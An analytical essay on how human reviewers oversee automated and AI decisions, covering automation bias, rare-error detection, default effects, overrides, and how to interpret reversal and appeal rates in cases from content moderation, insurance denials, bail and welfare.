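A written explanation should in principle help a reviewer find mistakes. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested this on real applications to MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In the study, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries in the first round of a health equity competition. They made some decisions without AI help, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale.

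| | Share of entries passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's recommendations | 42% |
| Evaluators without AI | 68% |
| Evaluators with the recommendation | 62% |
| Evaluators with the recommendation and a rationale | 57% |

The rationale mattered mainly when GPT-4's objection was subjective. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators without AI reached the same decision only 24% of the time. Seeing the recommendation raised this by 20 percentage points, and seeing both the recommendation and the rationale raised it by 32. When GPT-4 objected on objective grounds, which evaluators could check against the application, agreement rose from 59% to around 80% whether or not they saw a rationale. GPT-4 influenced experts about as much as it did other evaluators.

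Agreeing with GPT-4 more often is harmful only if GPT-4 was wrong, and the evidence on that point has changed between versions of the study. In the first, evaluators who saw only the recommendation picked better entries than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that, across 3,002 decisions, evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a further revision in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and the rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In all three versions, the rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than the bare recommendation alone.

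The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment seemed to benefit from explanations, perhaps because they could check each step of the reasoning against the scan. An evaluator who reads that a project lacks originality has nothing comparable to check. Having something to check cannot be the whole answer, since Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on an experiment with images of skin lesions in which explanations could also do more harm than good. But the participants were primary care doctors and laypeople, who may not have known enough to check the explanations against the images.

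People can also become more convinced of a wrong answer by researching it. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that most but not all of the answers were right; the actual share was 75%. After reading each answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI.

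On average, doing the research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The second wave of participants received a $15 bonus for each correct judgement, but this did not prevent the effect. An answer usually contains several claims, and Recchia and colleagues think that people who confirmed one claim took that as support for the conclusion. The freelancers got about 74% of the questions right, compared with 73% for ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers.

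### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even without a machine's advice, people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

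People miss rare targets partly because they give up each search sooner when they rarely find anything. Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicate that they also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many misses were hasty key presses, and found that most of the effect vanished when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group still found the effect with more difficult images.

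Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed mammograms with known results into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added set, compared with 12% when they read the same set in a session where half of the images showed cancer.

Reviewers of automated actions are searching for errors, which are rarer when the system is more accurate. Suppose reviewers examined all 10,000 of a system's actions and missed the wrong ones at the same rates as the volunteers missed tools.

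| | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong actions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 70% |
| Errors reversed | 840 | 70 |
| Errors left standing | 160 | 30 |

The reviewers of the more accurate system do a worse job, but the system still leaves far fewer errors. Even if they approved everything, 100 errors would stand instead of 160. But a smaller improvement in accuracy could leave more errors uncorrected. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1.5% and the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, the share of actions left wrong would rise from 0.8% to 0.9%.

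The second set of numbers is invented, and nobody has established how steeply catch rates fall for moderation decisions, insurance denials or agents' commands. Finding a tool in a picture is also a different task from judging whether a denial was fair. But the low-prevalence effect and the attention account both predict, for different reasons, that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Both fit Anthropic's finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands hidden among routine ones.

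### Judges and officials who resist advice

Judges often disregard risk scores. Many American courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give most weight to the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the assessment in some cases but not in others.

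Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. This does not show that the tool influenced them, because they would presumably have made many of the same decisions without it. Seeing the assessment did not significantly change how often they made mistakes, either by releasing people who went on to reoffend or by being too strict with people who did not. Following it more closely might not have helped. One analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations were wrong about reoffending more often than the judges' own decisions, and unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail.

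Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac, who found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check a machine less as they get used to it. However, these studies measured outcomes across all cases and did not plant errors, so they did not measure how often judges catch them. Judges also hear from the prosecution and the defence and are used to deciding alone, unlike a moderator working through a queue.

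Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

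In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of who gave it. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. Selective agreement may also occur in real sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges in Virginia departed from the tool's advice, they were more lenient towards some groups but gave Black defendants longer sentences.

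Doctors, too, sometimes benefit little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 American doctors, found no significant improvement when they could use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors may have disregarded correct answers, but they may also have asked less useful questions than the researchers who tested the model.

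*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The paper compares the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison cannot show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake in an assessment.

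### When overrides make decisions worse

Reviewers who often disagree with a system may still be poor at finding its errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The recommendation counted as the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it first. Participants earned more if the final prediction was accurate, but received no feedback during the task.

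Participants' changes made the predictions less accurate overall. Participants were also less likely to change a recommendation that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did change one that was far off, they tended to change it by less. The two researchers write on Oxford Law Blogs that this is probably the most worrying result, since a human reviewer is supposed to stop the worst mistakes.

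The participants had no information about the pupils beyond the nine facts given to the model. Nothing would have marked out a pupil who did much better than those facts suggested, so the model's largest errors were also the hardest to see. Call workers in Allegheny County were in a better position because they could look up a family's original records when the score was faulty. The experiment therefore applies best to reviewers who have only the system's inputs.

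Recchia's team ran an earlier study that allows a rough count of helpful and harmful overrides. In it, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a language model whose initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. They knew that the model was usually right. The published figures imply these results:

| | Model's initial answer right | Model's initial answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
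| Participant's final answer right | about 473 | 72 |
| Participant's final answer wrong | about 103 | 120 |

Participants went against the model's initial answer about 175 times, or in 23% of cases, and about 103 of those departures were mistakes. Participants scored 71%, whereas always accepting the initial answer would have scored 75%. They deserve only part of the credit for the 72 successful departures, since in 20 of them the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

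Bail judges show a similar pattern, though individuals differ widely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will commit an offence or miss court. The sample had only 62 judges, so the findings about the successful minority are tentative.

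A reversal is evidence of an error only to the extent that the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. For example, an agency that set its reviewers a reversal quota would raise its reversal rate but could easily make its decisions less accurate.

### What predicts deference

As in triage, the most important condition is probably whether the reviewer has knowledge that the system lacks. The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined 106 experiments. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Recchia and colleagues summarise the same analysis as showing that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at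 a task can presumably tell when advice about it is wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also rely more on an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently, and that junior and non-specialist staff more often agree with wrong outputs. In the mammogram study, too, the least experienced readers were misled most often. The evaluators in the Harvard experiment are an exception, perhaps because expertise is less useful for judging the promise of a new venture than for reading a scan.

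According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on trust in algorithmic advice find that people distrust and override it even when they know it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Senior staff are therefore likely to catch more errors but also to reject more correct outputs.

It is uncertain whether people follow advice more when they are told it is automated. Sele and Chugunova found that people followed a model's recommendations more closely than almost identical ones from a person, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no difference. There is firmer evidence, at least from the cockpit-style experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, that a heavy workload and a long run of correct outputs make people more likely to accept what a system produces. A content moderator or claims reviewer with a long queue and a mostly accurate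 system works under both conditions.

The design of the screen may make reviewers more likely to agree. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes systems like Catalonia's RisCanvi, in which the software's assessment appears first and the reviewer has one button to confirm it and another to change it. A reviewer can confirm the assessment without forming or stating a separate judgement, and a reviewer who considers a different answer starts from the software's.

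## Why actions stand when nobody acts: the evidence on defaults

When confirming an output takes less work than changing it, a reviewer may confirm it without believing it is correct. Unlike automation bias, the default effect does not depend on some trust in the machine. A moderator who thinks the classifier is poor may still leave a doubtful removal in place at the end of a long shift.

Most research on defaults is about people choosing for themselves, for instance about pensions or organ donation. Much less is about people reviewing a machine's actions, so part of what follows is inferred from research on personal choices.

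### Three explanations

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a default can work: through effort, an implied recommendation, and the way people measure losses.

Keeping the default takes no work, while changing it may mean reading a file, deciding what to do and filling in a form. If this effort is the main reason defaults stand, reviewers should reverse more actions when reversing becomes easier, whatever they think of the software. The default's advantage should disappear when confirming and reversing take equal work.

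People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted the person responsible for them. A moderator might take the removal of a post as a sign that the company wants such posts removed. This effect overlaps with automation bias, although the moderator may be trusting the employer rather than the software.

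The last explanation is that people compare each option with the status quo and give losses more weight than equal gains. In one experiment, labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. Once a post is down, restoring it could cause a new harm while leaving it down seems to change nothing, but if the post is still up, removing it is the change. Reviewers should therefore decide differently under provisional action than under ask-first approval, even with the same evidence and the same number of clicks.

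Loss aversion may lead the person affected to contest an action rather than let it stand. A parent whose Child Benefit stops probably compares having no payment with the previous month's payments, and so has a strong motive to object. If such parents stay silent, something other than loss aversion must explain it.

### Pensions and organ donors

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the standard pension example in 2001. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts their finding that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Employees could join or leave the plan under either arrangement.

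More recent experiments with British employers found an even larger gap. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied savings accounts that staff pay into from their wages. In one experiment, participation after nine months was 48 percentage points higher with automatic enrolment than with voluntary sign-up. Another employer switched to automatic enrolment for new staff only, and the gap was again 48 points in their eighteenth month. Average balances were only £114 higher in the first case and £193 higher in the second.

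The best-known example comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who in 2003 asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new American state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. The figure was 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when people had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the difference. The 79% figure also suggests that the "no" default held back many people who would have agreed if asked directly.

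Johnson and Goldstein found the same pattern across European countries. In countries where people had to sign up as organ donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In countries that presumed consent, between 86% and nearly 100% counted as consenting because they had not objected, including everyone who had never thought about the question. A platform that treats every uncontested removal as correct similarly counts a lack of objection as agreement.

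The difference in actual donations was far smaller. The same research estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities. The default mostly changed the register, and its effect on donations was limited because in most countries the family can still refuse, and a hospital must be able to recover and transplant the organ. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of this evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services.

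### The average effect and its critics

Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in arrangements, with 73,675 participants. Where people had two options, making one the default raised the share choosing it by about 27 percentage points on average. Results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired.

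Such averages can be too high if researchers and journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) tested for this bias in a larger collection of studies on "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations so that studies with different outcomes can be compared.

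| Analysis | Interventions | Average as published | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that alter the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The corrections point in opposite directions partly because their methods differ. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for gaps in the spread of results and concluded that some studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that one of their checks is unreliable when results vary this much. Maier and colleagues averaged over several statistical models of how studies get published. For the group that includes defaults, their corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided, which is a much weaker conclusion than the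 one in their title.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in individual cases. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire and that researchers hid most of those results. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired.

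In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object to averaging such different things. The largest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more pasta when the staff served larger portions, and the researcher who ran it told them it had nothing to do with nudging. They add that bias can go in the opposite direction with defaults, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone expects.

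These objections are convincing for defaults, since the pension and payroll results are too large and consistent for selective publication to explain. But the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular system. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, where people may hold firmer views. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of an effect for a wider range of environmental measures after correcting for publication bias.

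Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders judge which of the three explanations applied to each study. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed like a recommendation or the status quo, but the effort of changing the default made no detectable difference. The experiments rarely varied that effort, so they are weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile at first let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

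*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which a default in favour of the desired behaviour helped more when people had to decide quickly, and helped little or not at all when they had longer. If this holds for reviewers, defaults should have the most effect where reviewers spend the least time on each case, as in the batch refusals at Cigna.

### Why the effect on saving shrinks

Getting people into a pension plan is easier than raising their long-term savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine American workplace plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

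Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Many also rejected a second default, which raised their contribution rate automatically over time. Only 40% accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, the estimated gain at firms that introduced both defaults together fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers replaced optimistic assumptions with employees' actual behavior.

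People abandon defaults when they notice a loss, such as lower take-home pay, or when an event such as a new job makes them reconsider. Automated actions may give them fewer such prompts. A saver has decades to reconsider, but the user whose breast cancer post was removed had only until the end of October before restoring it lost most of its value. When an action matters for only a month, a default can decide the outcome even if its effect would fade over ten years.

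### Approving or vetoing a machine's actions

Aviation research is closer to the subject, because a machine proposes or takes an action and a person can stop it. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, mainly because it left them in control. They were more willing to let the automation act by itself when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. The automation had surprised more than three quarters of them at some point.

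Pilots can miss faulty proposals even when the automation needs their consent to act. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each, an instruction from air traffic control led to a conflict, either because its goals were incompatible or because the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

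This experiment separates two possible causes of a low reversal rate, the pull of the default and the reviewer's failure to recognise the fault. The proposed action was not already in place, but pilots still allowed it because they had not recognised the fault. Ask-first approval removes the default in favour of the machine's action, but it does not help the reviewer see what is wrong.

Olson and Sarter had no comparison group for management by exception, in which the automation acts unless someone objects. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) included that comparison in a study of people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both management by exception and manual control. Having to approve each action may have kept the operators' attention on it. If so, the benefit might fade with hundreds of requests an hour. Users of Claude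 Code, who approve nearly all of its permission prompts, are closer to that situation.

People who supervise by exception must also decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods put air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through scenarios from a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may have little evidence of a problem, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to solve it. Reviewers of provisional actions face a milder form of this dilemma whenever the harm grows while they investigate.

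### Drafted messages and suggested labels

Doctors in several American health systems now find an AI-written draft reply when they open a patient's message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. These professionals used the drafts 19.4% of the time, although better prompts had raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The system wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

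This is consistent with the research on defaults, because a draft stays unsent if the doctor does nothing. If a system instead sent each draft after an hour unless a doctor stopped it, we should not expect doctors to stop four fifths of the messages. We therefore cannot use the New York figure to predict how often people would veto a provisional action.

A low rate of use also doesn't show that doctors correct the drafts they do send. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-written replies with what physicians would write, using 146,000 real conversations. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and that they often create more editing work than they save. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)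 leaves measuring the time doctors spend on editing to future work. The comparison measured faults in the drafts, not how many of those faults a busy doctor would catch.

People who label data for research often accept a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers a language model's suggested labels for subjective material. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident and adopted enough of the suggested labels to change the overall distribution. If they had accepted suggestions only to save effort, they should have worked faster. The results fit better with workers treating the suggestions as implied recommendations, but automation bias would produce the same results, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish the two explanations.

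### When officials must explain a disagreement

An organisation can make an answer harder to give by requiring reasons for it. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends how officials should proceed with people who may face immigration enforcement. According to press reports in 2024 and documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but don't have to give a reason for accepting one.

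If the effort explanation is right, officials will accept some recommendations they doubt, particularly when they have many cases. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the design of the form, not from any measurement of what officials do. The written reasons could also be useful as a record of what the software got wrong. Accepted recommendations leave no such record, so a later auditor would know much more about the disagreements than the agreements.

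Kentucky's bail law shows that a default can be weak even when people must explain why they depart from it. The 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and to presume release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could decide otherwise if they gave a reason, and they often did. Megan Stevenson concluded that the law increased releases only slightly and that judges drifted back to their old habits within a few years. Her work with Doleac on sentencing in Virginia found a similar drift.

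The judges had firm views, long experience and the authority to act on them, and writing a brief reason takes little effort. They also had grounds to fear releasing the wrong defendant more than jailing one unnecessarily, since a released defendant who commits a serious crime may end up in the newspapers, while one who stays in jail unnecessarily seldom does. In Allegheny County, too, staff overrode a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. A small procedural requirement seems to matter most to people with no strong opinion about the case.

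### From choosing for oneself to reviewing an AI system

The best-supported finding that applies here is that an option is more likely to stand when it takes effect automatically. This holds in real decisions with money at stake, and also when professionals decide on someone else's behalf. For example, Simmons and colleagues cite evidence that defaults have large effects on whether doctors prescribe generic drugs. It would be surprising if moderators, claims reviewers and users of AI agents were immune.

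The 27-point average effect does not carry over to reviewers. If it did, reviewers who would otherwise split evenly over a set of doubtful posts might leave 64% down when software had already removed them, but take down 37% when software had flagged them. A professional with clear rules and enough time might show a much smaller gap, and one with a few seconds per post might show a larger one.

The idea that reviewers measure losses from the state an action has created is also an inference. The experiments mostly used a preselected answer on a form, whereas a provisional action has already changed something in the world, which could make the current state feel more settled. But a reviewer whose whole job is to look for mistakes may regard every case as open. A platform could test this by randomly assigning borderline posts to be removed before review or left up until review, and giving reviewers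 the same evidence and two equally easy buttons. If trust in the classifier were the only influence, the same share of posts would end up removed in both groups.

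## Comparing the cases: what a reversal rate says about errors

Reviewers who defer to software, or who leave a standing action alone, lower a system's reversal rate without making it more accurate. The table lists the reversal figures for the main cases alongside any evidence about errors that doesn't come from complaints. The Medicare Advantage estimate in the last column comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of randomly chosen denials.

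| Action | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Reversal rate | Error estimate from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by eight social media platforms, EU, late 2025 | 5% | 40% | 2% | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram (Meta's own worldwide samples) |
| YouTube removals, April–June 2020 | 2.9% | 50% | 1.4% | |
| YouTube copyright claims, early 2021 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3% | |
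| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 13% (in 2019) |
| Skilled nursing denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | |
| Child Benefit suspensions, 2025 | | | 60% | |
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–2015 | 7% | 92% | 72% | 70% of unappealed findings, after a full review |
| Robodebt debts from averaging | 0.1% (tribunal only) | 79% | 100% | All lacked a legal basis |
| VioGén risk levels | | | 5% | |
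| RisCanvi risk levels | | | 3% | |
| Polish profiles of the unemployed | | | Under 1% | |
| Allegheny mandatory investigations | | | 34% | |
| Code commits by Claude Code | | | 1.1% | 3.7% of various agents' merges needed a fix within 30 days |
| AI agents' actions on a user's computer | | | | |

An empty cell means no usable figure exists. For triage and code, staff or developers can change an action without waiting for a complaint, so contest and overturn rates do not apply.

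In every row with a contest rate, people challenged fewer than one in five actions, but at least 40% of the challenges succeeded. The British, Michigan and Australian scandals, where an agency or government dealt with every case, were the only ones in which more than half of all actions were reversed. The low reversal rates have different causes. For example, Polish clerks faced restrictive rules, while software developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it.

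Two of the rows show that appeals can reveal little about how often a system errs. People appealed 7% of Michigan's fraud findings and won 92% of the time. In 2019, according to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of the time. Despite these similar figures, Michigan's review reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, while the audit judged 13% of the 2019 denials to be wrong. The two reviews used different standards, but probably not different enough to explain a fivefold gap.

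### Who contests an action

The overturn rate depends on who complains as well as on how many actions were wrong. If reviewers decide every challenge correctly, then:

successful challenges ÷ failed challenges = (wrong actions ÷ correct actions) × (contest rate for wrong actions ÷ contest rate for correct actions)

In Michigan, about 11.5 appeals succeeded for each one that failed, and about 2.5 findings were wrong for each correct one. People with a wrong finding were therefore about 4.5 times as likely to appeal as people with a correct one. For Medicare Advantage in 2019, the same calculation gives a factor of at least 26, or 17 at the top of the audit's margin of error. A factor that large suggests that some appeals succeeded even though the original decision was not a mistake, for example because of new documents.

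*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, connects this problem to research on selective verification in medicine. If doctors take a biopsy only when a scan looks alarming, the share of biopsies that find cancer is a poor guide to how common cancer is among patients who never had one. Appeals similarly verify only the actions that someone contested.

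Legal scholars have studied the same problem in lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind this. Imagine every dispute placed on a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard at one point on the line. Each side estimates, with some error, where its own case lies. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that same chance by a large enough margin:

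plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages

If a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement and the damages are $100,000, they go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. Their estimates are then 50% and 16%, so they go to trial. If both place the case much further below the standard, the same disagreement about the facts gives estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases, and under certain conditions plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the legal standard is.

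Klerman and Lee conclude that the basic point about selection holds under nearly all models of litigation and has strong empirical support. The 50% prediction has much weaker support. Priest and Klein also appear to have been wrong that nothing can be inferred from win rates about the legal standard or the quality of cases. A change like the doubling of YouTube's overturn rate in 2020, when software replaced many reviewers, can be informative even though the level of the rate is not.

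The model only partly fits appeals against provisional actions. Insurers and platforms usually have no chance to settle before the first appeal, so obvious errors that might otherwise have been settled reach that stage. This may be one reason overturn rates can reach 80% or 95%. The people affected also often have more at stake than the operator, and Priest and Klein expected plaintiffs in that position to win more than half the time.

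To test a theory of selection, researchers need to know how the uncontested cases would have ended. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, used evidence from medieval England, where juries gave verdicts even in disputes that the parties had settled. The results fitted both Priest and Klein's predictions and rival models in which one side knows more than the other. Michigan's review is a rare modern source of similar evidence about uncontested cases.

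### Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court had to interpret conflicting reversal figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about human decisions. In 1972 a state agency concluded, largely from medical reports, that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the Social Security Administration stopped his benefits. He could have appealed and received back payments if he won, but a decision after a hearing took more than a year. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court had required such hearings for welfare payments in 1970.

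Groups supporting Eldridge argued that the high reversal rate on appeal proved the process was inadequate. The opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), gives three figures for the same system.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reversals as a share of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed further |
| 12.2% | Reversals at any stage, as a share of all denials |
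| 3.3% | Reversals after the reconsideration stage, as a share of all denials |

The 58.6% is an overturn rate and the other two are reversal rates. The government's 3.3% leaves out people who won at reconsideration, the first stage of appeal, where the median wait was two months. It is a reasonable measure of how many people won only after a long wait. Calling the 12.2% an "overall rate of error", as the Court did, treats every unappealed denial as correct.

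The Court called the statistics relevant but not decisive, mainly because people could submit new evidence at any time. New medical examinations were done in 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so a decision could be right on the evidence available at the time and still be reversed. Fifty years later AHIP, the insurers' trade group, made much the same argument about missing paperwork. Reversals overstate the number of errors when they rest on new evidence, and understate it when people with good cases don't appeal. It was impossible to tell from the figures before the Court which effect was larger.

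The Court ruled against Eldridge, with two justices dissenting. It weighed the hardship to recipients, the likely benefit of an earlier hearing and the cost to the government. It reasoned that disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve.

### Reversals as a minimum number of errors

Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can still establish a minimum number of errors, whoever chooses to complain. Suppose a platform makes D removals, of which F are wrong, and reverses R of them. Each genuine reversal identifies a different wrong removal, so genuine reversals cannot outnumber wrong removals. If a share ε of the reversals were themselves mistaken, then F is at least (1 − ε) × R. Dividing by D gives:

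error rate ≥ (1 − ε) × reversal rate

In the paper's example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, which allows 30,000 errors in one million removals. It reverses 47,000. If all the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were mistaken. The numbers are invented, and the paper does not test the method on real records.

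If few people complain, this minimum is less informative but still true. The platform also doesn't have to wait for the last appeal, because once it has made more than 30,000 genuine reversals, it has missed its target regardless of later results.

The argument holds only if the platform counts each removal once and every reversal belongs to one of the removals in the total. TikTok's worldwide reinstatements therefore cannot disprove its accuracy figure for Europe.

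The second reviewer must also have the same evidence and apply the same rules and standard of proof. HMRC did not meet this condition when it accepted telephone confirmations from Child Benefit claimants, and insurers do not meet it when they approve a request because a doctor has sent more records. A reversal must also be an admission of error, which rules out YouTube copyright disputes that uploaders win because the claimant never replies. The allowance ε can cover such cases, but only if someone can reasonably estimate how common they are.

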